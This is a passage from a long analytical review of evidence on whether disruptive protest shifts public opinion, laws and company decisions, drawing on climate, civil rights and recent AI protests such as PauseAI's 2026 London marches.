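Gethin and Pons think the Floyd protests may have changed opinion because they broke the accepted rules for demonstrations, but one wave of protest isn't enough to establish this. Most of the other evidence on disruption comes from experiments in which people read about a protest, and from polls taken around the time of climate groups' campaigns in Britain and Germany.

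### Protesters, cause and issue

Someone stuck behind a roadblock might dislike the protesters, agree with them about oil drilling, and think more about the climate that week than usual. The protest could look like a failure or a success in a poll, depending on which of these the poll measured.

Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022, wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its activists threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and interrupted Wimbledon, and critics often called these actions counterproductive. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, point out that this could mean the public turned against climate policy, or only against climate activists. In their 2023 survey, only 16 percent of people had a favourable view of the group, but 82 percent agreed that climate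 change was an important issue.

### What people say after reading about a protest

The best-known experiments on extreme protest are in *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which defines extreme actions as those that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. Across six experiments, with 3,399 participants according to the psychology site Psyciencia, people gave less support to movements that used more extreme actions, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion, and participants' existing politics made little difference. In five of the six experiments, extreme actions also reduced support for the movement's central cause.

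The researchers' explanation is that people judge the action immoral, so they feel less emotional connection with the protesters. They then stop seeing the protesters as people like themselves, and their support falls.

Violence is a separate question from disruption. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani and colleagues, 2021) combined psychological studies that compared support for violent and nonviolent movements. Nonviolent protest won more sympathy, with a Cohen's d of 0.39 in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. If one person read about a nonviolent protest and another about a violent one, the first would be more sympathetic about 61 times in 100 with a d of 0.39, and about 56 times in 100 with a d of 0.22. If tactics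 made no difference, the figure would be 50. Publication bias could explain the smaller gap in unpublished studies.

The gap arose mostly because nonviolent protest gained sympathy (d = 0.25). Violence had no clear effect (d = −0.04, with a 95 percent range of −0.19 to 0.12), though few of the experiments included a control group that read about neither kind of protest. Dahlum and colleagues, in *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, found the same preference for nonviolence among more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Respondents mostly thought nonviolence was morally better and cared less about whether it was more likely to work.

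These results fit Wasow's finding that violent protests lost the Democrats votes in 1968, but we can learn little from them about roadblocks, because the papers classify them differently. Orazani and colleagues counted blocking a road or peacefully occupying a government building as nonviolent, because it isn't meant to injure anyone or damage property. Feinberg and colleagues counted blocking a highway as extreme, so a campaigner could cite one paper to support a roadblock and the other to oppose it.

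Experiments on climate protest agree that disruption makes activists less popular, but they disagree about the cause:

- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a 2025 preprint, reports in its full title that support for climate policies fell too.
- *Out of the labs and into the streets* describes a large American experiment in which civil disobedience lowered support for the activists, compared with a legal march. It made no difference to support for their demand, an end to new oil and gas drilling.
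- Jarren Nylund of the University of Queensland and his colleagues tested 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Extreme actions cost the activist group support but may have raised concern about climate change, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, noticed that negative results come mostly from laboratory experiments with invented groups, while neutral or positive ones come more often from studies of real groups. They suggest that experiments capture the annoyance people feel when they first hear of a group, which fades as the group becomes familiar. That is plausible, but a real backlash would also be easier to miss outside the laboratory, where researchers have much less control.

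### Attention changes the sum

James Ozden, who founded the research group Social Change Lab, objects that these experiments leave out the main reason to be disruptive, which is to get coverage. Everyone in them reads about a protest, disruptive or not, whereas in real life a roadblock gets far more coverage than a march. He argues that a disruptive protest could win less support per viewer and still win more in total.

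Ozden's argument holds only if a protest's average effect on the people who hear about it is positive. In a hypothetical case, a million people hear about a march and it wins over 2 in every 100, gaining 20,000 supporters. A roadblock that wins over only 1 in 100 but reaches 5 million people gains 50,000. If the roadblock instead puts off 1 in 100, it loses 50,000, and the extra coverage makes the loss larger.

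An experiment that only compares extreme protest with moderate protest can't show whether disruption wins or loses support, because both could raise support or both could lower it. It needs a third group that reads about no protest.

### A hundred British news articles

The political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt and her colleagues collected every mainstream British news article they could find about disruptive environmental protest in the two years up to October 2025. They picked 100 at random, giving widely read articles a better chance of selection, and showed each one to about 26 people. They compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read no article. The sample was fairly representative of British adults in age, gender and politics.

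The preliminary results are in Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a blog post with a co-author:

| Outcome | People who read nothing | Effect of reading one article |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment among the country's top problems | 13 percent | +13 points |
| Supports three environmental policies, on average | 47 percent | +3 points |
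| Agrees "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54 percent | −5 points |
| Concern about climate change | not given | no measurable effect |
| Intention to act | not given | no measurable effect |

The post gives the effects as percentages, but they must be percentage points. A 13 percent rise from a base of 13 percent would be less than 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

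The rise in attention is by far the clearest result, though some of it may come from just reminding people of the issue. People who have just read about an environmental protest are likely to mention the environment when asked about the country's problems.

The 3-point rise in policy support is much less certain. A simple comparison of two groups this size would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, which gives a 95 percent range of about −1 to +7. Vandeweerdt and her co-author put the rise outside the margin of error, so they presumably used a more precise method, such as adjusting for differences between respondents. The fall in environmentalist identity would be just outside the margin of error even in the simple comparison.

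The results on policy support and environmentalist identity matter most for judging the protests, because attention goes up and down easily. Vandeweerdt and her co-author lean towards the view that the gain in policy support outweighs the loss of identity. They suggest that many readers were saying "I'm not like these environmentalists", which doesn't mean they cared less about the environment. Of the 12 colleagues they asked, six leaned towards policy support as the more important result, one leaned towards identity, and five thought it was too uncertain to call. The verdict "mixed but mainly positive" therefore depends on a judgement about which outcome matters more.

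Using real articles is a big improvement on using invented groups. Readers saw what newspapers had printed, including reports on long prison sentences for activists, and most of the articles featured Just Stop Oil. The researchers also tested whether readers' responses varied with features of the article, such as what the activists had done or how the newspaper described it, and found few differences. But even with the articles split evenly between two kinds, they could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more, so the type of protest could still have a modest effect.

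Video and social media, where many people see these protests, were not part of the study.

### From a survey answer to a vote

Vandeweerdt's study, like any survey experiment, recorded people's first reactions. It can't show how legislators or companies respond to a protest.

A change in opinion affects an election only if it lasts and matters enough to change someone's vote. As an invented example, suppose 3 in every 100 readers come to support a policy, a third of them still support it on election day, and one in ten of those vote differently because of it. That is 1 changed vote per 1,000 readers. Even this may be too high, because people who warm to climate policy may already vote for a party that favours it.

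Vandeweerdt and her co-author think the effects on votes could be real. The Conservative Party had just dropped its support for phasing out new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, and the researchers argue that the protests made this decision hurt the party slightly more with voters. That would follow if small effects build up as people read articles over two years. But each effect might also fade before the next article, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which happens. They also note that British attitudes became less pro-environmental over the period, though they could have shifted further without the protests.

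Social Change Lab found that disruptive animal rights protests can worsen people's attitudes to animals in the short term. But the group's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* cites its other research, which suggests that the damage doesn't last. If negative reactions in experiments fade like this, positive ones may too.

### Three years of Just Stop Oil

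Just Stop Oil got far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. Berglund and colleagues counted mentions in British newspapers from March 2022 to March 2025, when Just Stop Oil announced that it would stop its disruptive protests. In April 2023, its small protests overshadowed a London march by Extinction Rebellion that was at least a hundred times larger than any of them.

The coverage was less useful to Just Stop Oil than its volume suggests. Factiva, a news database that sorts articles by subject mainly with an algorithm, most often filed the stories under civil unrest or crime. About a third of Daily Mail articles mentioning the group called its members "eco-zealots". In April 2022, 19 of 27 Guardian articles clearly stated the group's demand, but in June 2023 only 2 of 34 did. By July 2023, 83 percent of the 250 people in a small online survey had heard of the group,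 but only 17 people could say fairly accurately what it wanted. Many of the others thought it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels immediately.

Just Stop Oil may still have pushed its issue up the agenda. Articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, just after a surge in coverage of the group. The increase could also have happened without the protests, because the government and the opposition were arguing about licences that summer.

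Support did not rise with coverage. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. Berglund and colleagues attribute this to the government, which presented new drilling as a way to depend less on Russia, and note that most of the shift was among Conservative voters. They doubt that Just Stop Oil caused it, because so few people knew what the group was demanding.

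That last argument is weak. The energy secretary was calling Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and voters can turn against a policy that ministers link to a group without knowing exactly what the group demands. By February 2025 opinion had returned to roughly where it started, so any damage was temporary.

Public concern about climate change barely moved in these years. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports three polls of about 2,000 people each, which Social Change Lab commissioned around the group's first protests in spring 2022. They also found no loss of support for climate policies. If different people answered each time, they could miss a fall of up to 3 percentage points. But the polls and the newspaper study do rule out the collapse in support that some critics had predicted.

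Disruption did hurt the protesters' own standing with the public. Berglund and colleagues found that only 29 percent of people favoured prison for non-violent but disruptive protest in general, but a 2024 poll found that a majority welcomed the sentences given to Just Stop Oil protesters.

### The radical flank effect

A disruptive group might also help its cause by making other groups look reasonable, which researchers call the positive radical flank effect. In the negative version, people hold the disruptive group's behaviour against the whole movement. The idea goes back to the sociologist Herbert Haines, who found in the 1980s that donations to moderate civil rights groups had grown as more militant ones emerged.

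Chenoweth and Schock (2015) list several ways radicals could help moderates. Moderates may seem less threatening to people in power, they may win over the wider public, or the radicals may cause a crisis that the government resolves by dealing with the moderates. These ideas come mostly from case studies of American movements, which are vulnerable to reverse causation. A group that is losing supporters to a moderate rival may turn to extreme tactics to get noticed, making it look as if the tactics caused the rival's success.

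*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 Americans and one on climate with 1,656. Participants first read about a group that used either peaceful marches or much harsher tactics. In the climate experiment, the harsher tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

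| Support for the moderate group | After reading about peaceful tactics | After reading about radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

In both experiments, the moderate group's support rose by a small amount, about 0.14 standard deviations. The radical group lost much more. In the animal rights experiment, its support was 0.95 points lower when it used radical tactics, about four times what the moderate group gained. Radical tactics did not change participants' views on the wider issues, such as climate policy. Making the radical group's demands more extreme, rather than its tactics, did little or nothing to raise the moderate group's support.

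Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours a positive result, because reading about two groups in quick succession invites a comparison. In real life, people might hear about a riot in March and a petition in June, and remember only that climate activists cause trouble. Opponents can also deliberately blur the difference between the groups. And because everyone in the experiments read about two groups, the results show that a moderate group does better beside a radical group than beside another moderate one, but not whether it does better than it would alone.

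Outside the laboratory, the main evidence is a study by Ostarek, Ozden and others of Just Stop Oil's 2022 protests on the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest*. The study compares polls from before and after the protests, so other news could explain some of the rise, such as the United Nations climate summit held the same month.

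Mayrhofer and colleagues looked for the effect in Germany, where Last Generation blocked roads and Fridays for Future held authorised marches. They collected 2,376 news articles and about 225,000 reader comments on the two groups. They used a language model, checked against human readers, to rate how favourable the texts were to Fridays for Future. They tested whether the texts were more favourable after a month of heavy coverage of Last Generation than after a month of heavy coverage of Fridays for Future.

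In news articles it did. But the main reason was that coverage became less favourable to Fridays for Future after it had been in the news a lot, and not that Last Generation improved its image. Among readers, the effect depended on politics. These are the changes in the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future:

| Newspaper | Per 10 recent articles on Last Generation | Per 10 recent articles on Fridays for Future |
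|---|---|---|
| Die Zeit (left-leaning) | +7 percent | −10 percent |
| Die Welt (right-leaning) | −5 percent | +4 percent |

The disruptive group seems to have helped the moderate one among already sympathetic readers and hurt it among other readers. Over longer periods, the benefit disappeared. Comments in Die Zeit grew more favourable as coverage accumulated, but only half as fast when the coverage was about Last Generation. People who comment on news sites are unusually engaged, so the general public may react less strongly. Simpson and colleagues found no such political divide in their experiments, where participants had no history with the groups.

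Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* calls the evidence on radical flanks mixed. Disruptive groups seem likely to give moderate groups a small, short-lived benefit in some settings, but nobody has shown that this benefit outweighs what the disruptive groups lose.

### Reviews by interested parties

Many of the reviews that campaigners quote come from organisations with a stake in the answer. Climate Emergency Fund pays for disruptive protest, and Berglund and colleagues report that it has funded many groups like Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab is close to protest movements. Its work includes original polling and is often careful, but its summary in *Protest movements* describes Wasow's 1960s results as a comparison of states, when he compared counties. *Do protests work*, by the PauseAI US donor, checks Social Change Lab's longer review and concludes that its main claims are sound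 but that it overstates the strength of some of the evidence.

In its review, Climate Emergency Fund rightly tells readers to be cautious about experiments that find a backlash, because the participants read about a protest once, in an artificial setting. But it gives no such warning when it cites an experiment in which Belgian politicians moved towards protesters' positions after seeing invented news stories.

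## Do protests change laws and company decisions?

Protests sometimes push an issue onto a legislature's agenda, but nobody has shown that they regularly get national laws passed. Campaigns against a single project or company decision probably win more often, though the evidence is mostly win rates with nothing to compare them to.

In the experiment that Climate Emergency Fund cites, Belgian politicians only had to state a position. Changing a law requires a majority and often takes several years, during which many other things happen.

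### Why laws are the hardest outcome to study

In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in central London. The share of British people who named the environment among the country's top three issues rose from 17 to 29 percent, according to polling that Climate Emergency Fund cites. In June Parliament set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. Ministers had already asked their official climate advisers about such a target in October 2018, before the group's first big protest, and the advisers recommended it in May 2019. The protests may have sped the law up, made it easier to pass, or made no difference.

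Laws are also too rare for ordinary statistics to work well. Suppose Congress passes an important law on an issue about once in ten years, and a researcher follows 14 waves of protest for a year each. About 1.4 laws would follow if protest had no effect, and about 2.8 if it doubled the chance of a law. But luck alone would produce three or more laws 16 percent of the time, so a researcher who saw three could not tell a doubling from chance. Many researchers therefore study hearings, bills and the votes of individual members, which are much more common.

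In *Initial research on social movements and protest* (2022), Social Change Lab reported "medium" confidence that protest can influence public opinion but "low" confidence that it can influence policy, citing mixed evidence. It based these ratings on the number of supporting studies. Two or fewer, or mixed evidence, meant low confidence, and seven or more meant high. A reader of the group's later report objected that counting studies would produce support for any method researched often enough, since some studies of a useless method will look significant by chance. Ozden replied that the group had also looked for contrary results and should have described the ratings in terms of the percentage of studies in favour.

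The group's later findings are much the same. In August 2022 Social Change Lab reported that most of the few studies it had found showed positive effects on policy, while some showed negligible effects. Ozden put the group's confidence in its policy finding at 40 to 60 percent. Some of the policymakers the group interviewed thought most movements had little impact, though they named a few that had changed British policy, mainly on animal welfare and climate. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* adds that effects on policy depend heavily on existing political structures and public opinion. The group also surveyed 120 academics, but its *Expert survey on social movements and protest* deals mainly with why movements succeed or fail rather than how often protest changes laws.

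The group estimated that Extinction Rebellion had prevented between 0.1 and 71 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions for each pound it spent, and called this its least certain finding.

### Bills after the 14 waves

In the revised version of their study, Gethin and Pons tracked the policies that politicians proposed and adopted before and after each of the 14 waves of protest. The protests had minimal effects on both proposed and adopted policies, except that legislative activity on racial issues increased after the George Floyd protests.

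The finding on proposals is more informative than the finding on adopted laws. Legislators introduce thousands of bills a year, and introducing one takes little effort. If millions of marchers don't prompt noticeably more bills on their issue, they probably don't prompt many more laws. A before-and-after comparison could still miss a law that took five years to pass, or a response that came before the march. Florida, for example, tightened its gun laws about three weeks after the Parkland school shooting of February 2018, two weeks before the national March for Our Lives.

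Eight months after Floyd's death, Stateline (2021) described a wave of racial equity bills in state legislatures, on policing, housing and health care. In Washington state, Senator Manka Dhingra introduced three bills on police accountability. But the killing and the protests happened within days of each other, so their effects on legislation are no easier to separate than their effects on public opinion.

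Legislators also responded to protests by restricting them. An earlier report by the free-expression group PEN America, which *Closing Ranks* follows up, found that many state bills seemed designed to target Black Lives Matter and anti-pipeline protesters. A simple count of bills that followed a protest could include such restrictions.

### Marches on Washington, 1972–1995

Gethin and Pons cover about five years, while Petrow's *The Role of Social Movements in the Macro Political System* covers 23, using the same New York Times protest data as Wasow. Petrow had seven people classify each cause as liberal, conservative or neither. He then added up the participants in liberal protests in Washington for each quarter from 1972 to 1995, excluding protests about abortion, and checked whether politics became more liberal afterwards.

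One of his outcomes was public mood, an index built from many surveys about how active people want the government to be. For the House and the Senate he used indexes of how often, and by how much, the liberal side won votes. For laws he used a running total that goes up by one for each important liberal law and down by one for each conservative one.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of one million marchers |
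|---|---|
| Public mood (0 to 100) | 4 points more liberal |
| House voting | 2 points more liberal |
| Senate voting | 2 points more liberal |
| Important laws, directly | no significant effect |
| Important laws, through mood and the Senate | about 0.9 on the running total |

So the direct link between marches and laws disappeared once Petrow took public mood and Senate voting into account. Marches may change laws by changing public opinion, in which case holding opinion constant hides their effect. Or opinion may have been moving anyway, both bringing out marchers and producing laws, in which case holding it constant correctly removes a link that the marches didn't cause.

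Petrow prefers the first reading because he used past marches to predict later changes in mood. The indirect effect in the last row of the table comes from a separate model that includes both routes. In that model, a million marchers raise mood by about 6 points, each worth 0.08 on the running total of laws, and Senate voting by about 4 points, each worth 0.10:

6 × 0.08 + 4 × 0.10 = 0.88

That is just under one extra important liberal law per million marchers. Petrow describes it as about 1 percentage point, which doesn't fit an index that counts laws.

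The timing supports his argument, but organisers plan big marches many months ahead and may choose a moment when opinion already seems to be moving. The estimates also rest on very few events, since in most quarters hardly anyone marched in Washington. Petrow counts 1.6 million people in by far the biggest quarter, the spring of 1993, mostly at a march for gay rights, but the crowds he lists for that quarter add up to only 1.35 million. His estimate implies that mood became 6.4 points more liberal as a result, yet Republicans won both houses of Congress the next year. Other forces could have outweighed the march, but they would have had to be strong.

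Petrow found no effect when he used protests across the whole country or counted protests instead of participants. He gives sensible reasons for preferring participants in Washington, but each extra version of an analysis makes a chance result more likely. He also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction and make statistical significance easier to reach. Even so, the Senate result is significant only at the 10 percent level. In the model with indirect effects, conservative protests also seemed to make public mood more liberal, the opposite of what he had predicted.

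### Agendas, votes and allies

Other long-run studies suggest that protest matters most at the start of the legislative process. According to Climate Emergency Fund's review, Olzak and Soule found that more environmental protest was associated with more congressional hearings on the environment between 1961 and 1990. King, Bentele and Soule found the same pattern for several American movements. But Olzak and Soule also found that the effect shrank after the agenda-setting stage and that protest had little impact on final policy.

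According to the fund's account of McAdam and Su's study, large demonstrations during the Vietnam War led Congress to vote on the war more often but didn't make the results more favourable to peace. Disruptive protests, many of them violent, led Congress to vote on it less often, but more of the votes went the protesters' way. These results make it hard to draw a single rule about tactics.

Two studies in the same review did find effects on laws. Walgrave and Vliegenthart estimated that in Belgium between 1993 and 2000, each extra demonstration raised the number of laws on its issue by 1 percent. Agnone found that between 1960 and 1998, each extra protest reported in the New York Times raised the likelihood of an American environmental law by 1.2 percent. If that is a relative increase, one extra protest would raise a 10 percent chance to 10.12 percent, and 20 would raise it to about 12.7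 percent. Agnone also found that protest and favourable public opinion each had more influence when the other was present.

Reviewers describe the evidence in opposite ways. Petrow describes a field full of null results, including a study by Giugni of the ecology, anti-nuclear and peace movements from 1977 to 1995. Climate Emergency Fund cites a review by Amenta and colleagues in which 50 of 54 movements had some positive influence. Both descriptions can be right, because a movement that lobbies, sues and endorses candidates for 30 years will usually gain something, whether or not its marches helped. The fund also notes that many of the 54 movements were very large, and that very large movements were more likely to succeed. Amenta and colleagues also found that movements struggle most where a lot of money or political power is at stake, and on military matters.

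Individual members' votes are easier to study because there are so many. A study of House votes in the civil rights era, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Are peaceful or violent protests more effective?* (2018), compared each congressional district with itself over time. Peaceful protests made members vote more liberally, but only on civil rights, while violent protests made them vote more conservatively on both civil rights and welfare. The Tea Party study also found that members moved slightly towards the protesters.

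A protest can show legislators how much people care about an issue, which a poll answer doesn't. The political scientist LaGina Gause argues that protests by people with little money or time therefore count for more, because turning out is harder for them. Inkstick's *Legislating Peace and Security Part I* describes her evidence from votes on civil rights in the early 1990s. Congress was more likely to act on an issue if people had protested about it, and legislators gave more weight to protests by low-income people and ethnic minorities than to protests by richer, whiter groups.

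Protest also seems to work better on politicians who are already sympathetic. The marches Petrow studied had more effect on the House and the Senate when Democrats held more seats. *Protest Matters* (Archibong, Okafor and colleagues, 2026) used Nigerian public finance records from 1988 to 2016 and found that protests brought more government money to a region only if it was politically aligned with the government distributing the money. Protests in other regions brought no extra money, and protesters there faced more police violence.

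### Coal mines and pipelines

A group that opposes a pipeline may need only one regulator to refuse a permit or one bank to withdraw, rather than a majority in a legislature. Delay is also expensive in itself. A company that has borrowed $500 million at 8 percent pays $40 million in interest for every year that a court case or blockade holds up construction.

The most widely quoted figures come from Temper and colleagues (2020), in *Movements shaping climate futures*, who mapped resistance to energy projects around the world. Climate Emergency Fund gives these rates for fossil fuels:

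| Projects that met resistance | Share | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mines and power plants | 28 percent | Cancelled or delayed |
| Oil and gas extraction | 18 percent | The movement's demands met |
| Fracking | 26 percent | Cancelled |
| Pipelines | 39 percent | Stopped, suspended or lost key investors |

The fund concludes that the movements were "highly effective at stopping fossil fuel projects". The rates don't show this, because they include no comparison with projects that nobody opposed. Companies often cancel or delay energy projects because prices fall, borrowing becomes more expensive or a cheaper fuel becomes available. If 20 percent of unopposed coal projects were also cancelled or delayed, resistance would account for at most 8 of the 28 percentage points.

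Even a comparison with unopposed projects could mislead. Campaigners may pick weak projects they think they can beat, which would make resistance look more powerful than it is. They may instead pick the biggest projects with the richest backers, which would make resistance look less powerful than it is. As with Chenoweth's campaigns, failures may also be easier to miss than successes.

The four rates can't be ranked either, because each measures something different. A pipeline that lost an investor and then found another may count as a success for protesters, while a fracking project that stopped for two years may not. Temper and colleagues also found that many movements wanted other things besides cancellation, such as a democratic say in energy decisions or Indigenous leadership, so a project that went ahead on better terms might be a partial win.

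A fairer test would match opposed projects with unopposed ones of the same type, size and year whose finances were equally healthy before the protests began. Without that comparison, a campaign can't use the rates to estimate how much its own protest would improve the odds.

The evidence that protest changes climate legislation is even thinner. *Free-Riding for Future* (2021), a field experiment on climate protest in Germany, found no solid evidence at the time that such protest had affected climate policy.

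### What a protest costs a company

Share prices give a cleaner test, because they change every trading day and researchers can compare a company with the rest of the market. Researchers measure the abnormal return, which is the change in a share price minus the change predicted from the market's movement that day. If shares that usually track the market fall 0.3 percent on a day when the market rises 0.5 percent, the abnormal return is −0.8 percent.

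In *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, King and Soule (2007) studied protests against American companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. Share prices fell by 0.4 to 1.0 percent on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. They fell more when the newspaper's story was longer. The number of protesters and the number of organisations behind the protest made no difference, and boycotts did no more damage than other tactics. For Congress, by contrast, Petrow found that the number of marchers mattered but the number of protests didn't. This may be because investors care about bad publicity and legislators care about voters, but each result comes from a single study.

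For a company worth $10 billion, a fall of 0.4 to 1.0 percent is $40 million to $100 million. The accusation, rather than the protest, may have caused some of that loss. A newspaper will give more space to a protest over a dangerous product than to one over a logo, and investors would worry about the product even without a protest. The sample also leaves out protests the Times didn't cover, which are presumably the majority.

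*Free-Riding for Future* summarises a study that found a similar result on a larger scale in Egypt, using daily crowd sizes in the protests that brought down President Mubarak. On days of more intense protest, companies connected to the group in power lost value relative to unconnected ones, while companies connected to rival groups did not. Investors apparently expected the protests to end the privileges that came with ties to the group in power.

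A fall in a company's share price doesn't show that the company changed a decision. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021), a set of debate slides arguing the "yes" side, separates concrete concessions from symbolic ones and from mere gestures. It also cites lost sales, which managers may take more seriously than a two-day dip in the share price. Sales fell 4.7 percent after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales in 2009 during a boycott over its closure of a factory in Honduras. That November the company made a concrete concession by agreeing to rehire the workers.

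The Honduran case suggests that a company will give in when complying costs less than the boycott. Rehiring the workers of one factory probably cost far less than losing $50 million in sales. But almost no boycott costs a company as much as closing its main line of business would.

Campaigners tend to remember the cases that worked. In 2026 Michael Shank argued in *From Target to Disney, 2025 proved boycotts work* that recent consumer campaigns had succeeded. Disney put the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel back on air within a week of suspending him in September 2025. The quick reversal makes it more plausible that public anger was the cause, but celebrities and politicians also objected. Two well-known cases also can't show how often boycotts fail.

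### Are narrow targets a better bet?

Narrow targets are probably easier to win. A few people make the decision, protesters can put direct pressure on them, and one refusal is enough to stop something, whereas many people must agree to pass a law. Protests may also be able to influence city governments. Climate Emergency Fund cites a study by Campbell, who found that police killings fell by 13 percent over five years in cities that had a Black Lives Matter protest in 2014 or 2015. Those cities may already have been more willing to reform their police, but the estimate is larger than any researchers have found for national laws. Local votes on data centres are a similar target today.

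The victories are smaller, though. If a company cancels a coal mine and other mines make up 70 percent of the lost output, the campaign has prevented only 30 percent of the coal it set out to stop. A company that stops doing something may also lose business to a competitor that continues. A national law covers everyone in the country, so it can be worth pursuing even when the chance of success is much lower. In a hypothetical case, a campaign could have either a 20 percent chance of stopping one project or a 1 percent chance of winning a law that stops 50. On average, the first option stops 0.2 projects and the second stops 0.5. The local campaign would be the better choice only if the chance of winning the law were below 0.4 percent, and no study of protest is nearly precise enough to distinguish 0.4 percent from 1 percent.

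## What have protests about AI achieved so far?

Protests about AI have won press coverage, and the groups behind them have gained some access to politicians, but nobody has shown that the protests changed a law or moved public opinion. The protests are still tiny, and the largest, in London in November 2026, probably drew 1,000 people or fewer. Campaigns with narrow targets, such as a single data centre, have won far more than those with broad targets, such as an international treaty, though protest may not be the reason.

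### Counting the marchers

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants companies to stop building more powerful AI until they know how to make it safe. Only two people came to its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office that year, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). A protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen.

The first sizeable march was on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI and a new group called Pull the Plug led people past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated that about 300 people were there at the peak. Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500, including a discussion session afterwards. PauseAI's press release (2026) said "more than 300", while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) claimed "thousands".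 The campaigners' own figures therefore differ by a factor of six or more. The lowest is the most believable, because PauseAI had an incentive to give a higher number.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Main demand | Attendance | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | Heads of AI companies should publicly back a pause | about 300 | News site and organisers |
| 15 or 16 September | Downing Street, London | The government should stop the next generation of AI | unknown | – |
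| 16 September | Montreal | Opposition to an AI industry summit | about 100 | Reporter |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI race | about 24 | Television reporter |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | Freeze AI while Congress writes rules | about 24 in San Francisco | Reporter |
| 14 November | Paris, San Francisco, New York, Washington | A deal between the US and China to stop the race | unknown | – |
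| 21 November | London | Tighter regulation and a halt to advanced AI | "hundreds" or about 1,000 | News agency; unnamed source |
| 5 December | London | Regulation and limits on data centres | hundreds | News site |

The estimate of 1,000 marchers on 21 November is uncertain. It comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a short article on a small news site that doesn't name who counted the crowd. PauseAI called the march its largest yet, so the number may be the group's own. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported from London that hundreds of people marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street (*İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*).

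Britain has about 69 million people, so a crowd of 1,000 is 0.0014 percent of the population. The 3.5 percent that campaigners like to quote, which comes from campaigns to remove governments, would be about 2.4 million people, or 2,400 times as many.

PauseAI UK has said that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a crowd of 1,000 would take about 11 doublings, or six and a half years, to reach 2.4 million. But the rate depends on which crowd counts are right. If attendance grew from 300 in February to 1,000 in November, it doubled about every five months. If the November crowd was 500, attendance was doubling about once a year. The two marches are also not directly comparable, because Pull the Plug helped to fill the February one and PauseAI ran the November one.

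Individual protests in North America have been smaller. About a hundred people protested in Montreal outside a summit that drew more than 6,500 people from the industry, according to *« L’IA est une arme contre la population civile »* (Barrett, 2026). The next day, about two dozen people stood outside a software conference in San Francisco, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

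The "Freeze AI Now" rallies of 20 October were more widespread. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Irreplaceable organised them in 50 cities and campuses. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had launched the group only in August. About two dozen people attended the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If the other sites drew similar numbers, the national total was about 1,200. It could easily have been several times that, since San Francisco may not be typical.

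The organisers of the 14 November marches wanted President Trump and Xi Jinping to agree to stop the AI race. Trump was due in China on 18 November for a summit with Xi. The planned route in Paris ran from the American embassy to the Chinese one and on to the Trocadéro, according to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) describes the same demand for a treaty. Both pieces appeared before the march, so neither gives a turnout figure.

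### One movement or two?

The people on these marches have different aims. PauseAI worries mainly about future systems that could escape human control. Pull the Plug worries about what AI does now, including misinformation, surveillance, copied artwork and the growth of data centres. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops.

In February the two groups marched together, and Transformer saw the mixture as both an opportunity and a problem. One speaker hardly mentioned AI and talked about Apple's App Store prices instead. Many marchers brought up data centres and water use. Few of those the reporter asked had followed that week's big AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the call to march had reached people who don't work on AI.

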